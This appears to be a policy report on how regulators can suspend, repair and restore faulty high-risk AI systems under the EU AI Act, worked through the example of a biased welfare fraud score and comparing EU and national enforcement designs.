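| The vendor's servers | The vendor, for one customer or a whole country | Send a test case from a customer's account | Overnight jobs and access through resellers |
| The deployer's own computers | The deployer, or the vendor through a licence key or update | Visit the site and read the server logs | Backup servers and computers that are offline |
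| Partly on another company's model | The system's vendor, or the model's provider | Send a test case and look for requests to the model | An automatic switch to a substitute model |
| Anywhere, from openly published weights | Each organisation that runs a copy | Inspect the known users | Copies that nobody has reported |

A hosted service is the easiest to stop, but closing the agency's account could also lock the agency out of its own records. The agency should export its logs first, or keep access that lets it read them but not produce new scores.

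Suspending software that runs on the agency's own computers requires someone on site. EU authorities can order a company to make a product inoperable, but a remote command won't reach an offline computer. An inspector can check one agency with one server in an afternoon. If 300 clinics run the same scanner software, the regulator could ask each for written confirmation that it is disabled and visit 20 at random.

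Scores can also remain in case files after the software is suspended. A caseworker who opens a file a week later may still see "high risk" next to the claimant's name and act on it. The order should therefore require the agency to hide stored scores from caseworkers, and the inspector should open a few files to check.

When a vendor builds a system on another company's model, the regulator first has to find out which part is faulty. If the fault lies in the vendor's own instructions or cut-off point, the regulator can suspend that product alone. If the fault lies in the model, other products may share it and the vendor may be unable to repair it. The vendor could switch to a different model, but the regulator should treat the result as a new system and test it again.

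A vendor in this position can also complain to the Commission if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. A national authority shouldn't wait for the outcome of the complaint before protecting claimants from the fraud score.

Recalling a model requires knowing which versions are in use. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU when it publicly raised the possibility of a recall in September 2026. A national regulator could prepare by asking vendors of high-risk systems to report which model version they use and when it changes.

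Recall may be impossible once people have downloaded a model's openly published weights. If nothing else can remove a serious risk, the 2019 market surveillance regulation (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) lets an authority demand that a website take down content about the product and, if the website refuses, have internet companies restrict access to the site. This would slow new downloads, but existing copies would keep working, some of them abroad or under another name.

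The recitals of the 2026 amendment recognise a similar limit in the ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. What a provider must do to correct misuse depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open-source.

Orders against deployers are the realistic alternative. The EU database can help the regulator find public bodies, since they must register their use of most high-risk systems. Private employers have no such duty, so the regulator would have to issue a public warning and rely on tips from staff or applicants. It can hold each company it finds responsible, because a company that turns published weights into its own hiring filter becomes the filter's provider.

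### Keeping the service running

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend a risky system but has no rule on how to continue the service without it. A national law could require every public deployer to write a continuity plan before it first uses a high-risk system. The plan should name a fallback, the staff who will run it and how long they can keep going.

While the fraud score is suspended, the agency can keep paying claims and have caseworkers check a random selection. This would catch less fraud. If 30 of every 1,000 claimants commit fraud and the score finds 20 of them by flagging 136 people, checking 136 people at random would find about four. The agency would miss about 16 more cases, but it could go back to those claims later and recover at least some of the money.

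A hospital can tolerate less delay. Radiologists could read the scans themselves, starting with the most urgent, and send some patients elsewhere. If the fault arrived with an update, the previous version might be a safe fallback. The fallback shouldn't depend on the same supplier or model, or it could stop along with the main system.

A caseworker who has relied on a score to choose her cases for five years may also no longer be good at choosing them herself. Agencies should therefore practise working without the system, perhaps for one day a year, and record how many cases they can handle.

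If an agency has no workable fallback, the regulator may have to restrict the system instead of suspending it. The regulator should then set a deadline for the agency to build a fallback, because otherwise an agency could protect its system from suspension by failing to plan.

### Decisions the system has already influenced

A suspension order normally covers future use, so the law needs a separate rule for people whom the score has already flagged. The agency could sort them by how far their cases have gone:

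- If nobody has started an investigation, it removes the flag.
- If an investigation is open, it closes the case unless a caseworker has independent grounds for suspicion.
- If it has stopped someone's benefits, it resumes payment while a person who can't see the score reviews the case.
- If it has demanded repayment, it pauses collection and, if the review finds no debt, refunds the money with interest.

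The agency should pause investigations and collection as soon as the provisional order arrives. The full review can wait until the longer test confirms the fault. The agency should then write to everyone affected, because people can't appeal against a score they don't know about.

Some findings of fraud will still stand after the review. If payslips prove that a claimant hid her earnings, she will normally still owe the money, even if the agency investigated her because of a biased score. She may also have a discrimination claim, since people in the other group who did the same thing may have been less likely to be investigated.

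The AI Act is much stricter when police search recorded images for a suspect's face. If a judge or authority then refuses permission, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. The agency should not delete the fraud score's records, because claimants may need them to get their money back. It should keep them in a sealed file that only reviewers, courts and the claimants can use.

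### Repair, retest and staged return

The vendor now has to find the cause. Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider that learns of a risk to investigate with the deployer that reported it. If the cause is how the score treats irregular earnings, the vendor could average those earnings over several months.

The retest may need a larger sample than the test that confirmed the fault. Suppose the order allows a gap of at most three percentage points between the groups. If the repaired score wrongly flags 6% of 500 honest people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.9 to 2.9 points, so the score barely passes. If the rates were 7% and 6%, the auditor would need about 1,170 people per group to be equally confident that the gap is below three points. The auditor should draw new cases for the retest, since the vendor may have adjusted the score to fit the old ones.

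The score can then return in stages. For two weeks, it could run without caseworkers seeing its results, while the auditor compares its flags with their decisions. Next, the agency could use it in one office, with a second caseworker checking each flag. If the gap stays within the limit, other offices could follow. If the gap exceeds the limit at any stage, the agency should stop using the score without waiting for a new order.

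An EU authority may find it hard to impose these stages. Under Article 16 of the 2019 regulation, it can set prior conditions for supplying a product only if the danger is limited to certain circumstances or certain users. The simplest solution is for the vendor to propose the stages as part of its own correction.

The regulator should publish the order when it takes effect, and the retest results when the order ends. EU authorities must already publish information relevant to protecting "end users", but for a fraud score the end user is probably the agency that bought it. National law should require that the people a system scores get this information too.

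### The fraud score under three designs

The timeline below counts calendar days from the arrival of the 40 complaints. It compares the EU route with two national designs, one in which the audit body can order a suspension itself and one in which it must apply to a court. The time added at each step is marked S if it is a limit in EU statute, P if it is a limit proposed for national law, and A if it is an assumption.

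| Step | EU route | Audit body orders the stop | Audit body asks a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage ends | Day 3 (A) | Day 3 (A) | Day 3 (A) |
| Evidence is ready | Day 63 (A) | Day 10 (A) | Day 24 (A) |
| Vendor's hearing ends, or application reaches the court | Day 77 (S) | Hearing follows the order | Day 31 (A) |
| First binding restriction | Day 98 (S) | Day 10 (A) | Day 45 (A) |
| Final decision, before any appeal | Day 189, or day 281 after an objection (S) | Day 40 (P) | Day 135 (A) |
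| Avoidable wrongful flags before the restriction | About 840 | About 90 | About 390 |

The last row assumes that the agency scores 1,000 honest people from the first group each week. The score wrongly flags 120 of them. It would flag 60 at the other group's rate, so each week of delay adds about 60 avoidable flags.

Under the EU route, the authority has to evaluate compliance with the whole AI Act, which should take longer than testing for one fault. The table allows 60 days for this, then adds the minimum hearing and the maximum correction period, assuming that the vendor fixes nothing. The authority hears the vendor about the next step during the correction period, and notifies other countries on the day it restricts the score. The final decision comes at the end of the three-month objection period or, if there is an objection, at the end of the six months allowed by the European Commission's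 *Article 81*.

Most of the 98 days are not compulsory. With a three-week evaluation and a one-day correction deadline, the same authority could restrict the score on day 39. If it considered the risk serious and urgent, it could act on day 10 and hear the vendor afterwards. The vendor might challenge this by arguing that a wrongful flag is not a serious risk. The authority would have a stronger case if the agency stopped paying people as soon as the score flagged them.

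Two other routes could lead to an early stop. If the vendor reports a serious incident on day 15, the last day allowed, the authority has until day 22 to take appropriate measures. The agency could also act before either the vendor or the authority, under its own duty to suspend.

The EU route is most likely to stall during the evaluation. If the authority needs evidence from a company in another member state, that country's authority can take 30 days to supply it. A vendor could also make a partial repair just before the deadline and argue that it is adequate. The delay would be longest if the vendor had built the score on its own general-purpose model, because the AI Office could take four months just to reply to a request to act against the vendor.

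**An audit body with its own power** suspends the score after the quick test, under a provisional order that lasts 30 days. Its board must confirm the order by day 20. The longer test ends on day 24, which leaves 16 days for the hearing and the final decision.

This design leaves little spare time. If the agency's caseworkers start the sample two weeks late, the order could lapse on day 40 without a result. Pausing the clock for withheld evidence won't help if the audit body is short of staff. The body's board or a judge may also end the order early. Ending it early causes a delay only if the score turns out to be faulty.

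An audit body that needs a court order will probably wait for the longer test and then spend a week on its application. The table allows two weeks for a temporary order and another 90 days for a judgment. The court could restrict use of the score by about day 12 if it accepted the quick test and held a hearing within two days, but it could take months if it wanted its own expert.

If the body has to ask a minister instead, the result depends mainly on whether the minister must reply. With a limit of ten working days, the minister would have to decide by day 45. With a four-month limit, like the AI Office's, the decision could come as late as day 153. With no limit, the minister can leave the request unanswered, which is a particular risk when the ministry owns the score.

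### How the designs compare

| | EU route | Audit body orders the stop | Audit body asks a minister or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow by default, fast in an emergency | Fast | Depends on who must agree |
| Protection against error | Hearing first, then possible review by other countries | Board and judge check after the order | An outsider checks before the order |
| Cost | One investigation can serve many countries | One country pays for a full technical and legal team | Adds time in court or at the ministry |
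| Cross-border effect | All member states must act if the measure is justified | None | None |
| Independence | Varies between countries | Strong if ministers can't dismiss its head | Strong with a court, weak with a minister |

An audit body that can order a stop itself will mistakenly suspend more systems because it acts on less evidence, but those suspensions should be short. A vendor that waits 30 days for the result of a proper test loses sales, while a claimant who wrongly loses her benefits for that long may miss her rent.

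Review by other EU countries probably catches fewer factual errors than it seems to. Their authorities receive a description of the fault and the vendor's arguments, but are unlikely to repeat the test on the agency's files. They can more easily notice a misreading of the law or discrimination against a foreign vendor.

The longer test costs much the same in every design. It takes 200 working days of the caseworkers' time and perhaps 30 of the auditors'. At about €340 a day, based on the average staff cost that Spain's AI agency planned, the test costs roughly €78,000. Most of this pays for checking claims, so a regulator that budgets only for data scientists will not have enough money.

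EU countries can let their authorities reclaim all their costs from a company that has broken the rules. If the system turns out to be sound, the authority pays. This is fair to vendors, but a small authority may hesitate to test a suspect system if the test would use up much of its annual budget and the suspicion could prove wrong. A central fund for urgent tests would reduce that pressure.

The EU route has a much stronger cross-border effect than the two national designs. If the vendor has also sold the score to an agency in another member state, the EU route lets claimants there benefit from the first country's work. Under either national design, that agency could keep using the score.

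### What a country outside the EU can borrow

Most of the investigative powers do not depend on a single market. Any country can let inspectors buy software under a false identity, demand customer lists, and enter business premises. It can also copy the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system, the seven-day deadline after an incident report, the requirement to give written reasons, and the recovery of costs.

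A country of five million people can't put as much pressure on vendors as the EU can. A vendor that risks losing 27 national markets will usually repair its product, but it may leave a small market instead. Its withdrawal would protect people from the fault but could also take away a system that a hospital needs. Small countries should therefore rely more on orders to deployers and on purchase contracts that require repairs, access to logs and help with moving to another supplier.

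Regulators can also use investigations abroad. A law could require vendors to tell the regulator within three days when a foreign authority restricts the same version of a system. The regulator would then run its own quick test instead of copying the foreign order, because the fault might not matter locally. For example, a hiring filter that discriminates through German postcodes may work differently in Kenya.

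Accepting EU certificates would also save money, provided the regulator keeps its power to stop a certified system. But few certificates will cover hiring or welfare systems, since EU providers assess most of them themselves.

### What an EU member state can add

The 2019 regulation says authorities must have "at least" the powers it lists, and elsewhere it refers to additional powers under national law. Member states can therefore probably add an explicit order to preserve logs, a deadline for evaluations and a duty to answer an audit body's findings. The regulation sets no time limit for court approval of an order, so a country that requires such approval should set one.

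The 2026 amendment confirms that national penalties and enforcement measures may include warnings and non-monetary measures. This may give member states a basis for letting regulators suspend a system during the evaluation. A vendor could object that such a power bypasses the order of steps in Article 79. The power would be easier to defend if suspensions were short and required evidence of urgency, and if the vendor got a prompt hearing.

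New requirements for the systems themselves are harder to justify. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act harmonises the rules for selling AI systems, putting them into service and using them. If a member state required an outside audit before anyone could sell a hiring filter, it would probably be creating a barrier the Act doesn't allow.

Governments have much more freedom over their own agencies. Article 26 leaves deployers' other duties under national law in place, and the AI Act does not oblige a welfare office to use a fraud score. A member state could therefore require its agencies to commission independent audits, keep logs for several years, practise their continuity plans and review past decisions after a suspension. It could do this before the high-risk rules start.

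The EU may also change the underlying powers. In June 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described plans to review the 2019 regulation as part of a "European product act". Mondaca Gherardelli (2026), writing for the industry association Orgalim, argued that EU market surveillance "is still not working as it should". Member states could use the review to ask for a time limit on evaluations and a clear power to restrict a system while they investigate.
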